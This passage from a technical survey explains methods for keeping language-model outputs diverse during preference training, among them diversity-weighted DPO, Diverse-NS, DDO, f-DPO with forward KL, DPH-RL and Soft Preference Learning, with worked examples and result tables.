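Human writing can also supply answers that a model has stopped giving or never gave. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained on 421,330 stories from a Reddit forum where many users respond to the same prompt. Readers' votes determine which story in each pair is chosen. Diversity affects training only through a weight, δ_c, that multiplies the pair's ordinary DPO loss.

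The weight of a pair depends on the chosen story's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from all other stories for the prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations so that the smallest is zero and the weights for a prompt sum to the number of stories. If four stories have average distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55, their weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A pair in which the fourth story is chosen counts five times as much as one in which the second is chosen, and a pair in which the first is chosen has no effect. The distances can measure differences in meaning, writing style or both.

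The same weight works with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model and starts from the pretrained model. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen answer with a term that raises its odds over the rejected one, where odds(y) = π(y)/(1 − π(y)). The weighted loss is

−δ_c · [ log π(y_c) + λ log σ( log( odds(y_c)/odds(y_r) ) ) ]

with λ = 0.25 in the experiments.

Two stories are always equally far from each other, so when a prompt has only two, both get a weight of 1 and the loss reduces to the ordinary loss. At least half the prompts in the Reddit data have only two stories. With at most four stories per prompt, many winning stories had a weight of zero, and quality fell. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced diversity somewhat.

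Chung and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the Reddit stories before applying DPO. The Llama model trained with DPO weighted for both meaning and style wrote stories nearly as diverse in meaning as the human ones. Its stories scored slightly below GPT-4o's on quality, though the model that produced the scores predicted votes only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.51).

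For a human evaluation, five of the authors compared sets of four stories for 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written them:

| Question | Weighted DPO vs. GPT-4o | Weighted DPO vs. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

Only the comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights, since ordinary DPO trained on the Reddit stories was already more diverse than GPT-4o. The two versions of DPO differed statistically significantly in diversity but not in quality, and the raters barely agreed with one another about diversity (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They also read 100-word summaries rather than the stories, so their judgments concern plot more than prose.

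Samuel and colleagues compared the weighted method with ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 prompts from the same Reddit collection. Weighted DPO produced more distinct answers, 6.83 against 5.88, but scored 5.29 against 7.38 on MTBench and 56.6% against 81.7% on IFEval. The weighted DPO model fulfilled 29.6% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO and 4.2% for the starting model. The weighting may not have caused these worse scores, because the training data also differed: weighted DPO used human stories, while ReDiPO used filtered model answers. Samuel and colleagues did not run ordinary DPO on the human stories to separate the two effects.

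Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replace the single weight with a sum of four:

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

Each score describes the chosen answer and ranges from 0 to 1. Diversity is again the average embedding distance from other answers to the prompt. Surprise is how improbable the answer is under another language model, and quality comes from a reward model. Novelty compares the average distance in meaning between the answer's words with the same figure for the other answers. It uses the absolute difference, so an unusually monotonous text also counts as novel.

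In the experiments, adding the quality term raised quality but reduced the gain on whichever other dimension the training had targeted. Summing the terms helps to explain why. Suppose an unusual answer scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on the first three measures and a conventional one scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. With all coefficients at 1, their weights are 2.1 and 0.5, a ratio of about four to one. If both also score 0.9 for quality, the weights become 3.0 and 1.4, and the ratio falls to about two to one.

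The training data were 42,058 preference pairs from human responses to psychological tests of creativity. Each version of the model did best on the measure it was trained on, but this is weak evidence because the evaluation used the same formulas. In a blind human comparison, which is more informative but covered only four sentence-completion prompts, the version with every term except quality beat all the baselines, including ordinary DPO and GPT-4o. On automatic measures, ordinary DPO on these pairs already outperformed GPT-4o in creativity, so here too the human data account for part of the gain. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them, possibly because the human data include tests of malevolent creativity.

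Embedding distance can also miss what makes stories feel alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that the variety of emotional arcs and opening types in stories still collapsed in models trained with diversity-preserving methods.

### The bias toward short answers

Any method that selects for a diversity score also selects for whatever else raises that score. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverse, not Short* that longer stories had lower entropy and lower scores from ArmoRM, the reward model used in the DivPO experiments. When they used entropy to build DivPO pairs from short stories, the chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. A policy trained on such pairs could learn simply to write less. The effect depends on the task and the measure of rarity, since DivPO's answers in the general-instruction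 experiment were longer than DPO's.

Their alternative, Diverse-NS, controls length directly. A model writes a five-sentence story around three given words, then redrafts it under instructions to avoid common repetitions. The redraft becomes the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one, provided that the redraft

- has a reward at or above the median for first drafts
- has a higher reward than its own first draft
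- has higher entropy than its first draft
- differs from it in length by at most five words.

Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in entropy out of 200,000 such pairs. The chosen story in these pairs was on average only 1.35 words shorter than the rejected one. Redrafting can bring out stories that the model rarely writes unprompted, and training makes the model more likely to write them by default, but redrafting cannot supply ideas the model lacks.

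The gains were modest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average distance in meaning between words within a story rose from 0.852 to 0.858, where 90% of stories fall between 0.84 and 0.87, while the reward fell from 0.145 to 0.141. On the persona task, the share of unique cities rose from 33% to 42% for Llama but fell from 31% to 27% for Olmo-2-7B. Four annotators, asked which of two stories was more diverse, preferred Diverse-NS to the starting model in 50% to 72% of comparisons and to DivPO in 52% to 73%. These comparisons used the least similar pairs of stories, which probably made differences easier to see. A simpler version did nearly as well after replacing entropy and reward with word statistics that correlated only weakly with them (at 0.20 and 0.24). This suggests the redrafts matter more than the exact scores used to filter them.

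The trained models wrote longer stories even though the preference pairs were matched for length. Distance between words tends to rise with length, so the extra length could explain part of the improvement. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also ranked each story only against others with the same word count, using a collection of 800,000. Diversity still improved on most measures.

ReDiPO has no rule about answer length, and its effect on length varied by model and benchmark. On NoveltyBench, LLaMA's answers stayed at about 130 words, while Qwen's grew from 124 to 156 and OLMo's from 122 to 155. On the other four benchmarks, OLMo's answers became shorter, falling from 342 to 248 words on MTBench and from 190 to 121 on IFEval. Length alone cannot explain the extra variety on NoveltyBench, because ordinary DPO lengthened Qwen's answers almost as much without increasing the number of distinct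 answers.

### Keeping several successful routes

In tasks that take many steps, such as finding and buying a product online, diversity means having more than one way to succeed. Ordinary preference pairs compare a successful sequence of actions, or trajectory, with a failed one, and don't train the model to keep a second successful route. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this with a new data collection method and a new loss.

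Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) collects data by restoring the environment to a point partway through a successful trajectory. A larger expert model then proposes different actions from that point and plays each one to the end. Each resulting branch is labeled as a success or a failure.

For pairs of one success and one failure, DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss. For two successes, it sets a target for their relative probability. If q_ref(j) is the reference model's probability for successful branch j, rescaled so that the successful branches sum to one, the target is

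q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^α

With α = 1, the policy should keep the reference model's proportions, and with α = 0, it should make all successful branches equally likely. Ko and colleagues use α = 0.5. If branch u is nine times as likely as branch v under the reference model, the target ratio is three to one, or 75% and 25%.

The loss compares the policy's change in log odds, m = log(π(u)/π(v)) − log(π_ref(u)/π_ref(v)), with the change needed to reach the target, m*. In the example, m* = log 3 − log 9 = −1.10. With p = σ(βm) and p* = σ(βm*), the loss is

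−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when m equals m*, so training stops changing the odds once they reach three to one. If DPO treated one of the two successes as the winner, its loss would keep falling however large the odds grew.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two text-based game environments, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on WebShop, a simulated online store. They measured coverage as the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts. For example, if eight of ten attempts succeeded and used three different routes between them, coverage would be 0.3. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, and its last column divides coverage by success rate.

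| Model | Success | Coverage | Coverage per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivPO, probability criterion | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

DDO was the only method to raise average coverage above the starting model's. Judging by the last column, it appears to have done so by succeeding more often, since its successes were about as varied as before. That is still better than DPO, which made successes more alike. The extra routes also had some practical value. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful BabyAI trajectory, the DDO model recovered in 75.2% of cases and the DPO model in 69.7%.

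Imitating the successful branches with SFT was much less effective than DDO. Over the two game environments, SFT on the same branches for the same number of steps reached 64% success and 0.44 coverage, compared with 96% and 0.50 for DDO.

The new routes come from an expert with 122 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the policy, and the expert's size matters. With a 35-billion-parameter expert, success on BabyAI still rose from 0.82 to 0.87, but coverage was 0.48, slightly below the starting model's 0.49. Collecting the branches also requires returning the environment exactly to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated store but usually not after a real purchase.

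## Replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL and other f-divergences

DivPO and ReDiPO change the preference pairs but keep DPO's reverse KL penalty. Other researchers leave the data unchanged and replace the penalty because they suspect that reverse KL is itself a cause of mode collapse.

### Reverse and forward KL

The value of a KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over answers drawn from the policy. Forward KL is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the average of log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over answers drawn from the reference model.

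Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, and training makes B rare. If the policy gives B 1% of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. At 0.01%, reverse KL is 0.69 and forward KL is 3.91. Reverse KL cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.693) here because it averages over the policy's answers, which hardly ever include B. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, half of which are B, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of B approaches zero.

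The two KL values swap when the policy adopts a new answer. If the reference model gives C 0.01% of the time and the policy gives it half the time, reverse KL is 3.91 and forward KL is 0.69. Reverse KL therefore protects better against strange text that happens to earn a high reward, while forward KL protects better against forgetting.

Researchers usually call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the gap between them.

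Both belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(π, π_ref) = E[f(π(y)/π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π_ref

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), then f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. The α-divergences run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

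### DPO with other divergences

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to many of these divergences in a method called f-DPO. DPO depends on the constant Z canceling when one reward is subtracted from another. With a different divergence, the obvious derivation leaves a constant inside a nonlinear function, so subtraction doesn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues get around this by writing out the constraints on the policy. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a multiplier λ, and no probability may be negative, which adds a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each answer. At the optimum,

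R(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ − μ(y)

where f′ is the derivative of f. Since λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The other multiplier could differ between answers, but it must be zero for any answer with a positive probability. For both KL divergences, JS and the α-divergences between them, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. The optimal policy then never drops an answer completely, and μ(y) is zero throughout. The argument fails for the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², whose slope at zero is only −2. Under that penalty, a low enough reward can push an answer's probability to exactly zero.

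Substituting the reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss:

−log σ( β f′(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β f′(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. The ones cancel and the loss is ordinary DPO. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, which gives

−log σ( β π_ref(y_r)/π(y_r) − β π_ref(y_c)/π(y_c) )

The divergence determines how much each kind of change in an answer's probability reduces the loss. The last two columns of the table below show how much the expression inside σ grows, in units of β, when one answer's probability changes tenfold from its reference value.

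| Divergence | f′(u) | Chosen answer 10 times as likely | Rejected answer a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| JS | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| α = 0.5 | 2(1 − u^−0.5) | 1.37 | 4.32 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 0.90 | 9.00 |

Under forward KL, raising the chosen answer's probability above its reference level adds at most 1 to the reward margin, before scaling by β. Training therefore reduces the loss mainly by making rejected answers less likely, and gains little from putting more probability on an answer that is already likely.

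### Diversity and accuracy in the f-DPO experiments

In an initial experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The models' entropy was lowest with reverse KL and highest with forward KL. They also tried the new penalties in PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Subtracting a forward KL or JS penalty from the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary much more than reverse KL. Adding the penalty to the loss as a separate term worked better.

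Their main comparison used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled 25 answers per test prompt at temperature 1.0. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the samples overlaps, so a lower score means more diversity. The last column is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Unique word pairs |
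|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL raised the share of unique word pairs by 39% relative to reverse KL, but its accuracy was 13 points lower, at 54.3%. Accuracy appears to be the share of held-out answer pairs in which the trained model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. All six accuracy figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 answer pairs. With so few pairs, forward KL's accuracy is within the margin of error of guessing. The forward KL model's output may be more varied largely because the model learned little from the preferences.

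The table has one setting per divergence and no row for the model before preference training, so it can't show whether reverse KL with a larger β would have produced the same trade-off. Sampling temperature had a much larger effect than the divergence on how varied the wording was. At a temperature of 1.4, the share of unique word pairs was 0.657 with reverse KL and 0.708 with forward KL.

JS looks like the best compromise in accuracy, since it trails reverse KL apparently by a single test pair. GPT-4, judging on MTBench, also rated the JS model's answers above those of the reverse KL model. But the JS model was hardly more diverse than the reverse KL model. GPT-4 rated the α-divergence models below JS and slightly above forward KL, so the more diverse models again had lower quality.

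### The target distribution under a forward KL penalty

The same optimum condition shows where reinforcement learning with a forward KL penalty would end up if training were perfect. Setting f′(u) = −1/u and solving for the policy gives

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

The constant Λ is slightly larger than the highest reward, by the amount that makes the probabilities sum to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this solution for the case where the reference model can already give at least one answer with the highest reward.

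Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.01, the probabilities sum to one when

0.005/(Λ − 1) + 0.005/(Λ − 0.9) = 1

which gives Λ = 1.00525. The weaker answer has a probability of 0.005/0.10525, or about 4.8%. Under reverse KL, the odds against it are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and its probability is 0.005%. A user who drew ten samples would have a 39% chance of seeing the weaker answer under forward KL and a 0.05% chance under reverse KL.

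The gap between the penalties depends heavily on β:

| β | Weaker answer under reverse KL | Weaker answer under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

When β is small, the weaker answer's share under forward KL is roughly β · π_ref(y) divided by the difference in reward. Cutting β to a tenth cuts the share to about a tenth, whereas under reverse KL the share shrinks exponentially.

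This slow decline also keeps some probability on bad answers. If the second answer had a reward of 0 instead of 0.9, forward KL at β = 0.01 would still give it a probability of 0.5%. Reverse KL can match forward KL's 4.8% for the answer with reward 0.9 if β rises to 0.0334, and an answer with reward 0 would then be less than a trillionth as likely as the best answer. In this example, reverse KL with a larger β keeps the nearly best answer as well as forward KL does and suppresses the bad one far more.

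### The objection to the mass-covering account

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are a poor guide to what reverse and forward KL penalties do in reinforcement learning. The usual illustration fits a bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, which is misleading because a bell curve can have only one. When they let the fitted distribution assign a separate probability to every option, minimizing either divergence reproduced both peaks. A language model can also represent many peaks, so the illustration isn't a good reason to prefer either divergence.

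They also point out that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, while the aim of training is to reach the target distribution. For reverse KL this makes little difference, because maximizing the standard objective also minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), the reverse KL to a fixed target. A forward KL penalty has no such equivalent. To see why, compare how each objective changes with the probability of one answer. The derivative of the penalized reward is

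R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y)

and the derivative of −KL(h ‖ π), for some target h, is h(y)/π(y). Since the probabilities must sum to one, the two may differ by a constant c and still produce the same updates. Setting them equal up to that constant gives

h(y) = β π_ref(y) + (R(y) − c) · π(y)

Unless every answer has the same reward, h depends on the current policy. Adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is therefore not the same as minimizing forward KL to a fixed target, and the resulting policy may not be mass-covering. Minimizing forward KL to the target would mean imitating samples from it, which is a different kind of training.

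Both penalties can also produce a concentrated target, as the example with β = 0.001 shows. In a simulation with 100 options and two groups of high-reward options, GX-Chen and colleagues found that each penalty kept both groups at some values of β, while at others nearly all the probability went to one group. Under both penalties, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so a rare answer does not gain on a common one that is equally good. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the rewards need to change and propose a method that raises the rewards of rare good answers.

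Given this objection, forward KL's one remaining advantage is its slower decline when β is small. This could matter in practice because many runs use a small β. But the claim is about a perfectly trained policy, and experiments are needed to show whether real training runs benefit.

### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested several divergences in reinforcement learning on database queries and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), applies the divergence only to questions that the starting model already answers well:

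1. Sample eight answers to each training question from the starting model.
2. Put a question in the "near-perfect" set if at least six of the eight are correct (seven for Qwen models). Put the others in the exploration set.
3. Draw one more answer to each near-perfect question and store it if it is correct. Otherwise, discard the question or move it to the exploration set.
4. On the exploration set, train with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty.
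5. On the near-perfect set, ignore the reward and minimize the divergence from the starting model, using the stored answers. Multiply this loss by a weight η and add it to the loss from step 4.

With forward KL, the loss in the last step is −log π(y) for each stored answer, plus a constant. Minimizing this loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier correct answers, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal. The objection about gradients does not apply to this step, because there is no reward and the target is fixed. The method also needs less computation, since the reference model doesn't have to run during training.

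The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a set of questions that a model must turn into SQL database queries. Spider is a similar benchmark that was not used in training. Greedy accuracy is accuracy on a single attempt. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and looser limits on how far an update can raise a token's probability. It is the closest baseline because the methods below it in the table use most of its settings.

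| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
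| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL were practically tied on Bird, but on Spider forward KL scored 5 points higher with sixteen attempts and 6 points higher with one. The gap was wider still when Li and colleagues gave the SQL-trained models mathematics problems, because rehearsal helped preserve skills that the models weren't practicing. Averaged over six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, the starting model scored 60.4%, forward KL 61.0%, JS 60.2% and reverse KL 48.5%.

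No method in the table recovered the starting model's pass@16 on either SQL benchmark. Li and colleagues also tried rehearsing more questions, using all 8,958 for both rehearsal and reward training. With the JS divergence, this raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's.

Li and colleagues tested variety more directly, starting with a model that could solve SQL problems in five styles. After training, they sampled 32 solutions per question. Most solutions were in a single style with reverse KL, while the model trained with forward KL still used several.

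The mathematics experiments used two models trained on a separate set of problems. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks. Mean accuracy is equivalent to pass@1, and pass@k uses 64, 16 or 8 attempts depending on the benchmark.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, mean | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mean | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.0% | 55.1% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
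| GRPO | 20.9% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 20.1% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 21.3% | 54.4% | 41.4% | 70.4% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 22.1% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 70.7% |

Llama lost much less pass@k with DPH-RL than with reverse KL, and its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher. The Qwen result is weaker than it looks, because forward KL's 2.4-point lead over reverse KL in average pass@k comes entirely from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Those competitions have 30 problems each, and forward KL solved five more problems in total across the two. The differences on the other five benchmarks add up to zero.

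### Whether the divergence explains the difference

The reverse KL runs applied the reward and the penalty to every question, whereas the forward KL run separated the questions into two sets and used stored answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the divergence. The α-divergence runs are a better control because they use the same two sets and the same η as the forward KL run. As α moved from 0.2 through 0.8 to forward KL, pass@16 rose steadily on both SQL benchmarks. But the same η may have a stronger effect with one divergence than another. For JS, raising η from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%, a larger change than the one from α = 0.2 to forward KL.

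The label "reverse KL" is also less certain than it seems. GRPO implementations usually estimate the penalty for each sampled token as

v − log v − 1, with v = π_ref/π for that token

This estimate equals reverse KL when averaged over samples from the policy. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that the average gradient differs from the gradient of reverse KL. They obtain −E[∇ log π], with tokens drawn from the reference model, which is the gradient of forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. Li and colleagues describe their reverse KL baseline as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation, so it may have had this gradient too. If so, the stored answers and the separate treatment of near-perfect questions would explain their results better than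 the direction of KL.

Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, scores each token by taking the answer's GRPO score and subtracting β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) over that token and all later ones. The sum includes later tokens because an early token influences everything that follows it, so it should be penalized partly for later departures from the reference model. FRPO treats the sum as part of the score and does not differentiate it, which avoids confusing the two gradients.

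Yao and colleagues compared the two directions of KL within FRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, and found that reverse KL did better on mathematics. With the nonnegative estimate described above, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). Forward KL led only on AIME 2025 (18.9% against 11.8%). The size of reverse KL's advantage is uncertain because a small change to the estimate affected the results more than the direction of KL did. After they subtracted an average KL value from the penalty, reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell to 68.3%, below forward KL's 75.2%.

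Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. The source of the training samples may also matter. FRPO updates the policy on answers it has just written, so an answer the policy has stopped giving rarely contributes to the forward KL estimate. DPH-RL uses stored answers from the starting model and keeps training on them even after the policy has stopped producing them.

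## Soft Preference Learning and other objectives that control entropy separately

The reverse KL penalty has two parts. One rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, and the other penalizes it for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model. f-DPO replaces the whole penalty with another divergence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which keeps both parts but gives each its own weight.

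### Splitting the KL penalty

The two parts are an entropy and a cross-entropy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own answers, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the same answers. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both by β, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. SPL instead maximizes

E[R(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

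where α sets the entropy bonus and β the cross-entropy penalty. With α = β, this is the standard objective. The best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α)

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, as in DPO, gives a loss for preference pairs:

−log σ( α log(π(y_c)/π(y_r)) − β log(π_ref(y_c)/π_ref(y_r)) )

The only change from DPO is the coefficient on the policy's log ratio.

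Suppose that a share p of raters prefers one answer to another. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly makes exp(R) proportional to each answer's share of the raters, so the solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, the odds are 4 to 1, and SPL raises these odds to the power 1/α. The table shows how often the best policy gives A when the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, and when it assigns B a much higher probability.

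| α | β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 94% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 31% |

The first row is ordinary RLHF or DPO with a typical β, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one. The last row is ordinary RLHF with β raised to 1, which reproduces the raters' split if the reference model is neutral. If it isn't, the reference model's bias outweighs the raters' preferences. SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 stays close to 80% with either reference model.

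### A temperature on whole answers

The SPL solution is the DPO solution for the same β, raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to 1. Sampling at temperature t raises probabilities to the power 1/t, so α/β acts as a temperature. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the temperature is 2.

The usual sampling temperature flattens the distribution separately at each token, while SPL's temperature flattens the distribution over complete answers. Suppose a model first chooses "heron" 40% of the time and "dog" 60% of the time. It then names the dog Max 70% of the time and Rex 30% of the time, but never names the heron.

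| Answer | Original | Whole-answer temperature 2 | Token temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, Max | 42% | 38% | 33% |
| Heron | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| Dog, Rex | 18% | 25% | 22% |

The whole-answer temperature never changes the ranking of the answers, whereas the token temperature in this example moves the heron into first place. Slocum and colleagues regard preserving the ranking as an important advantage, because the answers that most people prefer remain the most likely.

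But preserving the ranking does not by itself keep text readable. Nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, so flattening the distribution over all possible strings would raise the total share of nonsense. If each token were independent of the ones before it, token-level and sequence-level temperature would be identical. A more likely reason for SPL's stability is that its DPO-style loss trains only on pairs of real answers. It adjusts their relative probabilities and does not directly train the model to make random strings more likely.

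### Diversity and quality in conversation

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They compared these models with a single DPO model sampled at various token temperatures, and also combined high temperatures with three filters on the next token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

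For each setting, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured embedding distance, logical disagreement and content diversity, with GPT-4o mini judging the last two. They plotted each of these against three measures of quality: win rate on Arena-Hard, the score from a separate reward model, and the cross-entropy to the reference model. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than plain temperature in all nine plots. It beat every sampling method in six, so in the other three a filter did at least as well in part of the range.

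When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model named her Dr. Amelia in both printed samples. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of DPO's two stories broke down into fragments of code and unrelated words. SPL with α/β = 2 named the doctors Dr. Alanna and Dr. Emma Hughes, in mostly coherent prose. DPO at temperature 1.4 and SPL with α/β = 2 gave a similar spread of opinions on 60 political statements, wider than DPO's at temperature 1.

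The quality of SPL's output also declined as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense. SPL is less practical than adjusting the sampling temperature because each value of α requires a new training run, while a user can change the temperature with every request.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset. They sampled 128 solutions per problem to measure pass@k for k up to 128. In GSM8K, they counted a problem as "hard" if Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, the hard problems were those at the highest difficulty level.

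| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K, easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

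On hard GSM8K problems, the better SPL model beat DPO by about 10 percentage points and temperature-scaled DPO by 4 points. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy problems, single-attempt accuracy fell by 10 points, and DPO also did best on medium problems.

SPL can score lower on single attempts but higher over many because it spreads its successes across more problems. Suppose a model solves one hard problem on 3% of attempts and another never, for an average of 1.5%. With 128 attempts, it almost always solves the first but never the second, so its pass@128 averages 49%. A second model that solves each problem on 1.2% of attempts has a lower single-attempt average but a pass@128 of 79%. Easy problems don't offer this gain because 128 attempts are nearly always enough to solve them. Duplicate solutions also matter. Between 30% and 40% of the solutions in a set of 128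 repeated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more unique solutions than DPO on GSM8K.

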